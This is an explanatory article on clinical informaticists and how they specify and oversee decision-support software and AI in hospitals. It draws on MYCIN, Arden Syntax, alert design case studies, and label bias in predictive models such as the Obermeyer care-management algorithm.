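# Clinical informaticists and the specification and oversight of AI in hospitals

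## What clinical informaticists do

Clinical informatics is the design, running and evaluation of the information systems clinicians work in. Clinical informaticists (also called "informaticians") are doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals who have also learned to build and evaluate those systems, which makes theirs a hybrid role. The American Board of Preventive Medicine, which certifies physicians in the field, describes their work in *Clinical Informatics*. They find out what information clinicians and patients need, study and refine how care is delivered, develop software that advises clinicians, and help hospitals buy, customize and improve their systems. Much of this work involves specifying what software should do and monitoring how it behaves in use.

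### An order and an alert

Clinical informaticists do most of their work in or around the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patient records and clinicians place orders. *Use and satisfaction with key functions*, a 2013 survey of primary care providers in Texas, describes a common commercial EHR. The software handles orders, prescriptions, notes and test results, keeps running lists of each patient's medications, allergies and problems, and has a pop-up warning about drug interactions.

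Suppose a doctor admits a 74-year-old woman with a urinary infection. The patient takes warfarin, which slows clotting, and the doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding. Before the order goes through, a warning covers the screen, and the doctor has to either cancel the order or give a reason for keeping it. She already knows about the interaction, but the patient's allergies rule out the obvious alternatives, and she plans to check the patient's clotting every day. She selects "will monitor" as her reason and continues with the order.

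Software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice of this sort is called clinical decision support (CDS). The term also covers reminders, risk scores and order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition. The box was an interruptive alert, a pop-up that the clinician must answer before continuing, and the doctor's dismissal of it was an override. An override can be correct, and the doctor's probably was. But if hundreds of useless alerts had led her to stop reading them months ago, she would have made the same click, and the EHR's log would look much the same.

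A warfarin warning, for example, comes from a rule that somebody wrote by hand: if the patient is taking drug A and the clinician orders drug B, show this text. EHRs come with some generic rules, such as a warning about duplicate orders. Features for a particular specialty often come later, through customization that users request and guide, according to *The Effect of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, a 2024 study of a Canadian clinic for inflammatory bowel disease.

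Developers build a predictive model from the records of many past patients, including what happened to each, instead of writing rules by hand. A program uses these records to fit a formula that turns blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements into the probability of an outcome, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next few hours. People still have to choose which outcome to predict, how high the probability must be to trigger an alert, and who should receive the alert.

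Hospitals use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft replies to patients' messages, summarize charts, and write up visits from recordings of the conversation. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) now lists the tools that write up visits, which it calls "ambient documentation tools," with electronic health records and clinical decision support among the systems informaticists fit into clinical work. The person setting up a language model writes its instructions in ordinary sentences, and the same instructions can produce different text each time.

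### Saying what a system should do

A system's objective is what people have actually built or trained it to achieve. This may differ from the aim of whoever asked for it, because the software can follow only what someone put into it. A rule's objective is encoded in its conditions, a predictive model's in the outcome it learned to predict, and a language model's in its training and instructions. Specification means stating an objective, with its conditions and exceptions, precisely enough for a system to follow.

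Even a simple request can leave out much of the detail a rule needs. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, describes an alert meant to stop clinicians from ordering live-virus vaccines for immunosuppressed patients, whose immune systems may fail to contain the weakened virus. Any doctor understands that request, but whoever writes the rule has to define exactly which patients and vaccines it covers. A patient who has taken high-dose steroid tablets for a month counts as immunosuppressed, but one who uses a steroid cream generally does not. Some people with HIV can safely have certain live vaccines if their immune cell counts are high enough. For patients who have finished chemotherapy, the writer has to decide when the rule stops applying. The rule must cover the nasal flu vaccine,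 which is live, but not the injected one. The EHR may also have no record of an immunosuppressive drug that the patient received from another hospital.

Doctors settle these points case by case, often without noticing. A rule needs the answers in advance, defined in terms of data the EHR contains, and each answer changes which patients the alert protects and how many clinicians it interrupts unnecessarily. Every cautious answer adds to the alert burden, which is the time and attention that alerts take from the people who receive them.

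Oversight begins once the system is running. The doctor with the warfarin alert was doing case review, which means checking a single output before it takes effect. System oversight means monitoring the deployed system as a whole, with the power to change it or switch it off. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, makes a similar distinction. It proposes that an executive vet a hospital's AI models, track their performance and retire the poor ones, and that other staff check their use at the point of care, much as hospital pharmacists monitor the use of drugs. The two jobs need different information. Someone with the whole log can see that an alert is wrong nine times out of ten, but a doctor on the ward can't tell that from one patient.

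### How the profession formed

American nurses could be certified in informatics from 1992, two decades before physicians could (Lehmann, Gundlapalli and colleagues, 2018, *Five Years of Clinical Informatics Board Certification for Physicians*). AMIA began to press for a physicians' certificate in 2005. A 2009 federal law, the HITECH Act, paid incentives for "meaningful use" of EHRs, and *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist* (2022) dates the current era of the field from that law. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella body for specialist certification, lists 2011 as the year it approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty (ABMS, 2025). The first examination followed in 2013, and AMIA puts the first cohort at 456 physicians.

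Clinical informatics is a subspecialty, so every physician certified in it is already certified in a specialty such as internal medicine, pediatrics or pathology. The examination, as Lehmann and colleagues describe it, had 200 questions: 40 percent on health information systems, 30 percent on clinical decision making and improving care processes, 20 percent on leading and managing change, and 10 percent on the fundamentals of the discipline.

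Physicians could qualify through on-the-job experience until the 2025 application cycle ended. *Letter from the Chair*, by the certifying board's chair, O’Hara, reported a record number of clinical informatics applications in that cycle. New entrants now need a two-year accredited fellowship. These fellowships began in 2014, and counts of the programs range from 51 to more than 60. They are hard to fund. Lehmann and colleagues put the cost at $100,000 to $150,000 per fellow per year, and American hospitals cannot bill insurers for informatics work because it has no billing codes.

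Few physicians are certified in clinical informatics. *Clinical informatics subspecialists* (2020) counted 2,018 certified from 2013 to 2019. The new certificates that ABMS lists for 2020 to 2024 bring the total to about 3,200, in a country with more than a million certified physicians. The number of new certificates has also tracked the deadlines for qualifying through experience. The larger of the two certifying boards issued 397 certificates in 2017, as the experience route neared its first planned end, and 158 the next year.

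Clinical informaticists vary in how much they know about AI. *AI in Health Care*, a 2025 letter in favor of the profession, cites a survey in which 37 percent of fellows had built AI tools during their training. *People, process, technology* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) notes that some former fellows felt highly trained in hospital operations but underprepared in AI, data science or cybersecurity.

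### Where they work

The best-known post is chief medical information officer, a physician executive responsible for how the EHR serves clinical care. Many hospitals also have a chief nursing information officer. Two such officers describe different ways of working in Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are repositioning informatics*. Michael Durling of Albany Med in New York said that much of the work is still reactive, and he wanted informaticists involved as soon as a hospital starts choosing what to buy. At Summa Health in Ohio, Marc Benoy's informaticists no longer handle breakdowns, which go to technical support. Projects there that affect clinical workflows or sensitive data need an informatics review before approval.

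Pharmacist informaticists typically manage the drug content in the EHR, including dose limits and interaction warnings such as those for warfarin. Physician builders are clinicians with a certificate in building content inside the EHR. Vanderbilt has more than 80 of them, who can develop and maintain CDS. The certificate certifies skill with one vendor's tools, and a doctor can hold it without being a board-certified informaticist.

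Others enter the field through a master's degree. *Career Trajectories and Role Differentiation among Master's-Level Health Informatics Graduates* (Payne, Lalani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who finished accredited American programs between 2017 and 2024. About a third had held a clinical license before they started, most often in nursing or medicine. They reported 301 jobs, of which 113 were in hospitals. The largest group by type of work, 92 jobs, involved fitting information technology to how care is delivered. Some graduates had trouble finding work and said employers preferred people with clinical credentials.

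The job also exists outside the United States, but with less formal training and certification. Britain and Canada offer postgraduate study but no national board certification, and few European countries certify physicians in the field, according to Deliberato, Tachinardi and Mendonça (2026), in *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*. Brazil's health informatics society has offered its own certificate since 2011, but the medical boards don't recognize it. Most poorer countries rely on short courses and learning on the job. Britain also trains small numbers of non-physician scientists for the work. *Clinical scientist in clinical bioinformatics* (2026) reports that the health service's scientist training program advertised 33 places in clinical informatics from 2018 to 2025, compared with 114 in genomics. In Singapore, clinicians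 can count short informatics courses toward an executive certificate, according to *Outcomes of an Advanced Epic Personalization Course on Clinician Efficiency* (2025).

Deliberato and colleagues think countries without certified specialists will fall behind, and point out that the United States leads in studies that put AI into routine use in intensive care. This lead is weak evidence for certification because, according to the same article, the United States also holds most of the data that developers use to train medical AI.

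### Neighboring jobs

Several other people work on the same software in different roles. Deliberato and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that alerts too often in patients with chronic kidney disease. A plausible reason is that failing kidneys are one sign of sepsis, and these patients always have poor kidney function. A practicing clinician who advises the project will notice the useless alerts and complain, but cannot change them and has to return to patients. A data scientist can refit the model, but may not know which abnormal results are usual for which patients. The vendor's analyst probably understands the software's settings better than anyone on the ward, but works for a company with many other customers. A quality officer tracks sepsis deaths across the hospital, and could see a bad trend without being able to trace it to the model.

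In the article's example, the informaticist spots the pattern, audits the alerts, recalibrates the model and adjusts the alerts before staff abandon the tool. The example is hypothetical and comes from advocates of the role, and many hospital data scientists do understand kidney medicine. Still, it shows what is supposed to be special about the job, which is that the same person can recognize the clinical error and has the skill and authority to fix its technical cause.

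The certifying board has had to distinguish informaticists from advisers. It required applicants by the experience route to have spent three years in which informatics took up at least a quarter of their time and carried significant responsibility. In the examination's first five years, a growing share of these applicants failed to qualify. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of clinical experts whose work with IT departments on order sets, decision support and documentation did not meet the requirement.

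### The question and the usual answers

Putting a domain expert with technical training between practitioners and a system might improve the objective people give the system, help them catch the harm it does, or do neither. Clinical informaticists say that it helps, and *AI in Health Care* goes on to say that the leadership of hospital AI belongs to board-certified informaticists. AMIA told federal health technology officials that AI developers often lack local clinical expertise and that health systems lack the capacity to govern what they buy. Others would place the expertise differently. Neal Chawla, chief medical information officer at WakeMed in North Carolina, is putting informaticists into every specialty with nobody specializing in AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?*, while the physicians and data scientists in HealthExec's *‘Our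 patients are waiting’* want whole hospital departments for clinical AI. *A Call for a Health Data–Informed Workforce Among Clinicians* (2024) recommends that ordinary clinicians learn more about data themselves and get to know an informaticist who can help with the rest. Angus (2025), writing for a JAMA summit on AI, emphasizes measurement, arguing that whether these tools improve health for all will depend heavily on fast and reliable knowledge of their effects. If so, a hospital that measures well but employs no informaticist could do better by its patients than one that employs informaticists but measures poorly.

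## Eliciting requirements: from what clinicians mean to what a rule says

Requirements elicitation means finding out what a system has to do, both by asking the people who will use it and by studying their work. Asking clinicians what they want is not enough, because most will answer with a solution, such as an alert, and with a typical patient in mind. Whoever builds the alert also needs to know the exceptions, when a warning would be useful, and facts about the work that are too familiar for anyone to mention.

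Emergency nurses at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas wanted a warning before they gave an oral drug to a patient with a suspected stroke who had not yet had a swallowing test. A stroke can impair swallowing, so a pill may end up in the lungs. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hospital turned this request into a rule. An early version checked for oral drugs scheduled at set times. The team ran it silently on real patients, recording when it would have fired without showing the warning to anyone, and found that it was missing some of them. Staff in that department often order oral drugs "as needed," and the rule did not check for those orders, although the nurses' request covered them.

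### MYCIN and the knowledge engineer

In the early 1970s, a group at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It was an expert system, meant to reach a specialist's conclusions by applying a specialist's knowledge, stored as if-then rules. Much of the medical knowledge came from Stanley Cohen, the chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who was also learning computer science, turned what they told him into code. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the group's 1984 book, credits much of the early success to how quickly Shortliffe could produce a working program that showed the two physicians the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting.

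The field came to call someone in Shortliffe's position a knowledge engineer. Another chapter of the book, *Knowledge Engineering*, describes the routine. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer changes them and reruns old cases to check that they still work, and the two discuss any problems. The expert then tries new cases until one goes wrong, and they repeat the process. They stop when a substantial number of new cases have run without trouble. The hardest part came before this routine, when the engineer had to help the expert break the subject down into concepts a program could use.

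The chapter reproduces a rule entered in 1974. The user types, in English, that an organism is probably a Bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood, and "you think" it entered through the gut. When prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user types 9. The program then prints its own version for approval. It splits "gram-negative rod" into two conditions, one for how the organism stains and one for its shape, replaces "probably" with "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)," and omits "you think."

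The .9 was harder to elicit than it looks. MYCIN's designers called it a certainty factor, and they asked experts how much more strongly they believed a conclusion *h* after learning the evidence *e* than they had before. For evidence in favor of *h*, a strictly probabilistic version would be roughly

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a finding raised a doctor's estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent, the factor would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. But the experts' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave the infection untreated. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, concedes that the factors mixed the two, and that separating them would have required more precision than the experts were "willing or able to supply." Luckily, MYCIN's rules did not depend on precise values, and four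 or five grades of certainty were enough.

The group had also wrongly assumed that an expert could write rules without learning how the program would use them. MYCIN disregarded a possible cause until the evidence for it passed 0.2, so two rules that each gave streptococcus a factor of 0.1 were not enough, on their own, to put it on the list of causes to consider. A doctor who didn't know about the threshold could write two medically sensible rules that had no effect. This is early evidence for the hybrid role, since recognizing the mistake requires knowledge of both the medicine and the code.

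### The bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the Stanford work, described getting knowledge out of experts as the bottleneck in building such programs. He argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's performance comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and much less from its general reasoning method. Textbooks don't contain much of this knowledge, and experts can't just dictate it, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Someone has to uncover it by working through many specific problems, usually with the expert, though occasionally that person is the expert.

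Eliciting rules from an expert could be quick when the subject was narrow. PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital, had 55 rules. Engineers drew them from one lung physiologist using 100 chosen cases, in less than 50 hours with him or her. On 150 other cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with human ones about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one grade in severity counted as agreement. So a clinician who can also program is not always necessary. However, the test measured agreement with human readings, so it could not catch an error by the expert that the engineers had written into the rules.

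Stanford also tried to do without the knowledge engineer. A program called TEIRESIAS let a specialist who disagreed with one of MYCIN's diagnoses trace it back to the faulty rule and correct it. Specialists never used the whole program routinely, and *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the group's attempts to reduce its dependence on knowledge engineers "largely unsuccessful." Such tools could suffice for very simple subjects, but experts seemed to have less time for complex ones.

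MYCIN never ran on a hospital ward. In an early evaluation, most of a panel of expert judges rated its decisions as the same as or as good as their own in 90 percent of cases. But each consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, though other computers in the building could have supplied some of the answers. The project began as a plan for a monitor that would warn doctors about inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, and the group chose consultations partly to avoid linking three hospital computers. The group retired the rules in 1978. It had elicited in great detail how specialists choose antibiotics, but learned much later how much effort a busy doctor would accept to get their advice.

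### Rules that clinicians could read

Arden Syntax is a standard format for medical rules, intended to let hospitals share them and to let clinicians read and even write them. *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (HL7, 2011) dates the first version to April 1992. HL7, a standards body for health data, has published the later versions. *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) traces the design largely to two existing hospital systems, HELP and the Regenstrief Medical Record System.

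Each rule is a separate module containing the logic for a single medical decision. A "data" section lists what to fetch from the patient's record, and an "evoke" section names the event that triggers the rule, such as a new laboratory result. The "logic" section holds the condition, written in something close to English, and the "action" section holds the message or other response. A doctor with no programming experience can read a simple logic section and see whether it is medically correct.

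The plan ran into trouble with the data section because hospitals store the same facts in different places and under different codes. The standard therefore leaves each hospital to write its own database queries between curly braces, which informaticists call the curly braces problem. A hospital that borrows a module gets the logic but still has to work out where a potassium level or a drug allergy is stored in its own records. Only someone who knows the local database can do that, and the clinician who approves the logic may never look at the queries. The missing as-needed orders in Dallas were a mistake of this kind in a different system.

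Arden has survived, but it did not become a common language for doctors. Diagnostic Imaging's *The Arden Syntax* (2000) said that one of the syntax's biggest problems was that few people had heard of it. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* still lists version 2.10 as an active standard and includes clinicians, knowledge engineers and administrators among its users. Many hospitals now build their rules in their EHR vendor's own tools, but somebody still has to match a clinical idea to a field in the record.

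### How to find out what a rule should do

Elicitation usually starts with interviews, and the useful questions are about particular events, such as what happened the last time a patient got the wrong drug and who noticed. In Dallas, a nurse informaticist and an EHR analyst met with the emergency nurses and their manager and wrote the request as a "user story," a sentence with slots for who wants something, what they want and why. The analyst then met with the department's nurses and doctors at least weekly to work out the details.

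In interviews, people often describe their work as tidier than it is. A nurse may explain that she checks the chart, scans the drug and gives it. Someone who watches her for a morning may see her scan three patients' drugs at the medication cabinet, because the scanner by the beds keeps losing its connection. An alert timed to the scan would appear too early and in the wrong room. Observation takes time, and people behave differently when somebody is watching, so a record of real orders is a useful second source.

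The next step is to walk through cases with a specialist. MYCIN's developers found that experts could criticize rules more easily when considering a specific patient than in the abstract, and that first attempts at rules were often too general. An informaticist can therefore take ten old charts to a specialist and ask whether the alert should have appeared for each one. When the specialist's answer differs from the draft rule's result, the specialist usually has a reason, often a condition that nobody has written down.

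A prototype reveals a different set of problems. The first version of the stroke alert linked to the page where nurses record the swallowing test, but the link did not work while a nurse was giving a drug. The team put the pass and fail buttons and the test instructions in the alert itself, which the nurses' representatives preferred. Interviews were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the nurses had no reason to know which functions the EHR could combine.

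Test patients are invented records with known right answers, and they should include some that no doctor would think to mention. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately entered into MYCIN that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it. The Dallas team also turned its requirements into tables of expected settings, which clinicians could review in a spreadsheet and a computer could check against the EHR. One table specified that the alert should stay silent for 24 hours after certain responses. The check found that someone had set this period to 2, which would have interrupted busy nurses repeatedly.

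Informaticists often use a checklist called the "five rights" of CDS, which Jerome Osheroff and colleagues popularized. According to the checklist, CDS should get the right information to the right person, in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time in their work. For the stroke alert, the information was that the patient had no recorded swallowing test, and the person was an emergency nurse. The format was an interruptive alert with buttons, the channel was the EHR, and the time was the moment the nurse scanned the drug. The checklist is good for catching alerts that go to the wrong person or arrive too late, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the rule picks out the right patients or whether the problem deserves an alert.

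After the first requirements, the stroke alert took three two-week rounds, and nobody reported a misfire once it went live. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers a single alert with simple logic, the article includes no comparison with alerts built in the usual way, and staff tend to report false alerts much more readily than missing ones.

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* that without a shared formal model of clinical care, developers "cannot derive implementable specifications from clinical need." They may be right about software that has to reason about a whole patient. The Dallas team, whose alert had only one task, managed well enough with regular meetings and a spreadsheet.

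### From a sentence to a rule

The request behind Vanderbilt's live-vaccine alert was to warn before a live vaccine is given to an immunosuppressed patient. Turning that request into a rule means specifying what almost every word in it means.

"Giving" a vaccine can mean at least two things in the EHR. A doctor may order it for a patient, or a nurse or pharmacist may give it under a standing order that covers every eligible patient. An alert that appears only when a doctor places an order misses patients vaccinated under the standing order. An alert that appears only just before the injection covers both groups, but by then the patient is waiting for the shot, and the person giving it may not be able to reach whoever prescribed the immunosuppressive drug.

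"Live vaccine" has to be defined by a list of products, because flu isn't the only disease with both live and non-live vaccines. American clinics used a live shingles vaccine for years, but its replacement isn't live, so a rule that lists only "shingles" would now warn about a vaccine that doctors specifically recommend for many immunosuppressed adults. Someone has to be responsible for updating the list when products change.

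"Immunosuppressed" is the hardest term to turn into a rule. Long-standing American guidance counts 20 mg or more of prednisone a day for two weeks or longer as immunosuppressive, and advises waiting a month after the patient stops. The EHR may have no field for how long the patient took the drug, and some prescriptions say "take as directed," so the rule has to estimate the duration from the number of tablets. Rituximab, an antibody that destroys certain immune cells, needs a much longer look-back because a single infusion suppresses the immune system for months. The medication list may not show it, since a nurse gave it in a clinic and the dose was recorded elsewhere. A diagnosis can also make the rule include someone who isn't immunosuppressed. For example, "leukemia" may stay on the problem list of a healthy adult who was cured in childhood.

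The writer also has to decide what the person who sees the warning can do about it. A lone "OK" button is easy to click without thinking. A more useful alert shows which drug or result triggered it, with the date, and lets the user cancel the vaccine or message the specialist. It also has to let the user continue, because the specialist may already have approved the vaccine.

A first draft, with only a few of the drugs it would need, might look like this:

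```
WHEN   a clinician orders a vaccine, or a nurse or pharmacist
       opens the record to give one
IF     the product is on the live-vaccine list
AND    at least one of these is true:
         - prednisone (or equivalent) at 20 mg a day or more,
           for 14 days or more, with a dose in the past month
         - chemotherapy in the past 3 months
         - rituximab in the past 6 months
         - HIV, with a latest CD4 cell count below 200
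           or no count in the past 6 months
THEN   show what matched, with its date
OFFER  cancel / message the specialist / continue and give a reason
```

Test patients show where the rule works and where it fails. The rule correctly warns about a man who has taken 40 mg of prednisone daily for three weeks. A woman with asthma took a high dose for five days last winter, but nobody removed the drug from her list, so the rule treats her as still taking it and warns unnecessarily. A third patient had rituximab eight weeks ago at a private clinic that doesn't share records with the hospital, so no warning appears. A child had a live measles vaccine yesterday, and today an oncologist orders chemotherapy. The danger is much the same, but the rule doesn't run because the request mentioned only the vaccine.

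Better logic, such as a second rule that runs when someone orders chemotherapy, can fix the child's case. In the private clinic's case the information is missing, so no change to the logic will help, but a nurse who asks every patient about recent infusions would catch it. Many clinics already have such a question on a form. Good elicitation will therefore sometimes lead to a better form, with or without an alert.

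### When the experts disagree

Some of the numbers in that draft have no single correct value. Specialists differ, for instance, over whether a low weekly dose of methotrexate should rule out a live vaccine. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the usual way of building expert systems assumed that the knowledge already existed and that some expert could put it into words. When that assumption is false, the person asking the question helps create the answer. A doctor who has never had to set a limit on days of steroids will still enter a number if the form has a field for it.

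Drug interactions are a well-studied case. In *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2012), Phansalkar and colleagues convened a panel to choose interactions that every EHR should warn about. The panel included vendors of EHRs and drug databases, academic medical centers and agencies concerned with drug safety. Of 31 candidates, all supposedly high-risk, it approved 15 as combinations that patients should not take together. For other pairs, the danger could depend on the patient's condition or the timing of the doses. A second paper from the group, in 2013, listed 33 interactions that should not trigger interruptive alerts. Experts could thus agree on some pairs at each extreme, but commercial drug databases contain thousands of interactions, and each hospital or its vendor still has to make most of the decisions in between.

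Physicians also disagree when they grade language models' answers, so the problem isn't limited to rules. MYCIN's developers faced it too, and had no tool for reaching a consensus when experts used different concepts. Their best solution was to appoint a "czar" to keep the rules consistent. A clinical informaticist can do this job, and is better placed than most to see that two specialists' answers will conflict in the software. But consistent rules can still be wrong, and a czar with strong opinions can make a rule neater by leaving out a good objection.

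It helps to record why each answer was chosen. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules like MYCIN's leave out the models of disease that justify them, and that stating this knowledge explicitly makes a system easier to understand and modify. If the draft above gives only "6 months," nobody can tell later whether the figure came from a guideline, a specialist's caution or a guess.

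### Whose knowledge goes into the rule

A common objection to elicitation is that it turns the views of senior doctors into rules. This fits MYCIN, whose medical knowledge came from a division chief, a specialist and several physicians in training. The chapters on how the group built it describe no similar role for nurses or pharmacists. An alert written this way may be medically sound and still burden people whom nobody consulted. For the live-vaccine alert, a doctor might reasonably ask for a warning on every possible case, but a nurse running a vaccination clinic would then spend the day responding to warnings.

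Supporters of participatory design reply that these people should help define the problem before there is a draft to comment on. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) make this case for nurses in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. They criticize the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI for referring to "clinicians" and the "workforce" without naming nurses. They argue that because nurses enter much of the data in the EHR, they know which fields are reliable. They would also include pharmacists, social workers, and patients and their families. The live-vaccine example gives factual support for including patients, since the patient may be the only person in the room who knows about the infusion at the private clinic.

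The Dallas alert shows that this can work on a small scale. Nurses asked for the alert, helped to define it and would be the ones it interrupted. With most alerts, one group wants the warning and another has to deal with it. A pharmacist wants a warning that a doctor will have to answer, or a doctor wants one that will appear to a nurse. A meeting of all three may produce a longer list of demands without settling who gives way. Cary and colleagues therefore ask for protected time for nurse leaders and for committees with defined decision rights. They also acknowledge that few comparative studies have measured what nurses' involvement in design adds, and recommend that hospitals run their own trials.

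## Choosing what a model predicts

Choosing the outcome to predict is a large part of specifying a predictive model. A bad choice is harder to notice than a missing condition in a rule, because the model can predict the chosen outcome accurately and still direct care to the wrong patients.

### Target, label and proxy

The target is what people want to predict, such as a patient's need for care. The label is the value in each past patient's record that the model learns to predict. A label is a proxy when it stands in for a target that nobody measured directly, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to represent need.

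Labels also depend on how hospitals produce their data. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, give the example of a patient labeled "negative" for a disease because nobody tested for it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses this kind of problem as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not, so an untested patient gets the same label, 0, as a healthy one.

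More generally, suppose the label L equals the quantity of interest Y plus an error B:

L = Y + B

The best possible prediction of the label from a patient's information X is then

E[L given X] = E[Y given X] + E[B given X],

where E means the average over all patients with that information. An error that averages zero for every kind of patient does little harm, and an error that is the same for everyone shifts all the scores equally. But if the error differs between groups, and X carries information about the group, a perfect predictor reproduces the difference.

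For example, suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One gets all of it, while the other lives far from a clinic and gets only $8,000 of it. A perfect predictor of spending would score them 10,000 and 8,000, so a program that admits patients with scores above 9,000 would admit only the first patient. Collecting more data would make predictions of spending more precise, but no closer to need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats biased labels as a separate problem from having too few patients from some group in the data.

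Removing group membership from the inputs may not help either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyzes a model that screens applications using a biased label. The bias the model inherits from the label equals the difference in average error between men and women, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the inputs reveal an applicant's sex. A hospital model that never sees a patient's race can inherit bias in the same way if other inputs, such as past use of care, are related to race.

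### The care-management algorithm

The best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). It helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management," which gives people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year.

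The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

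The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. They linked each score to the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the year it was supposed to predict, and compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. But their costs were about the same. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The algorithm therefore showed little racial bias as a predictor of spending.

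Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap corresponds to the group difference in B. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The paper suggests several reasons, including transportation problems, too little time for appointments because of work or child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by clinicians.

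The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, so patients who have trouble getting care probably have more conditions than their records show. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

According to a widely repeated figure from the study, fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. The researchers got this figure from a simulation rather than by retraining the model. In the simulation, they kept replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

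### Changing the label

The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their labels. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
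| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because saving money was one of the program's goals. The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was normal, since the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge ten widely used algorithms. But these programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost or chronic conditions fits their purpose better than total cost. Using either still means assuming that the sickest patients benefit most, because none of the three measures how much the program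 would help someone.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The new label reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

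A hospital that can't change the label can still reconsider the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies. The equation above is a reason to be selective, because an input that mainly predicts the error B, such as distance from a clinic, may improve the prediction of cost but worsen the prediction of need.

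### Sepsis

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with more direct measures of health. A sepsis label is harder to check because no test confirms the diagnosis, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025) points out. Developers have to build the label from billing codes, published criteria or clinicians' orders, and each identifies different patients.

Billing codes reflect what doctors documented and how the hospital's coders interpreted it. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, Zhang, Kirchler and Wang (2026) pooled results for 98 models from 36 studies. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random one without it. Models with code-based labels averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 for all models. A plausible reason is that codes tend to capture sepsis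 that clinicians have already confirmed, which is easier to predict than its early stages. The studies also differed in other ways. Models using a stricter definition, Sepsis-3, appeared to perform worse, but the difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for sample size and several other factors. A developer who picks the label with the best score could still end up with a model that finds only the obvious cases.

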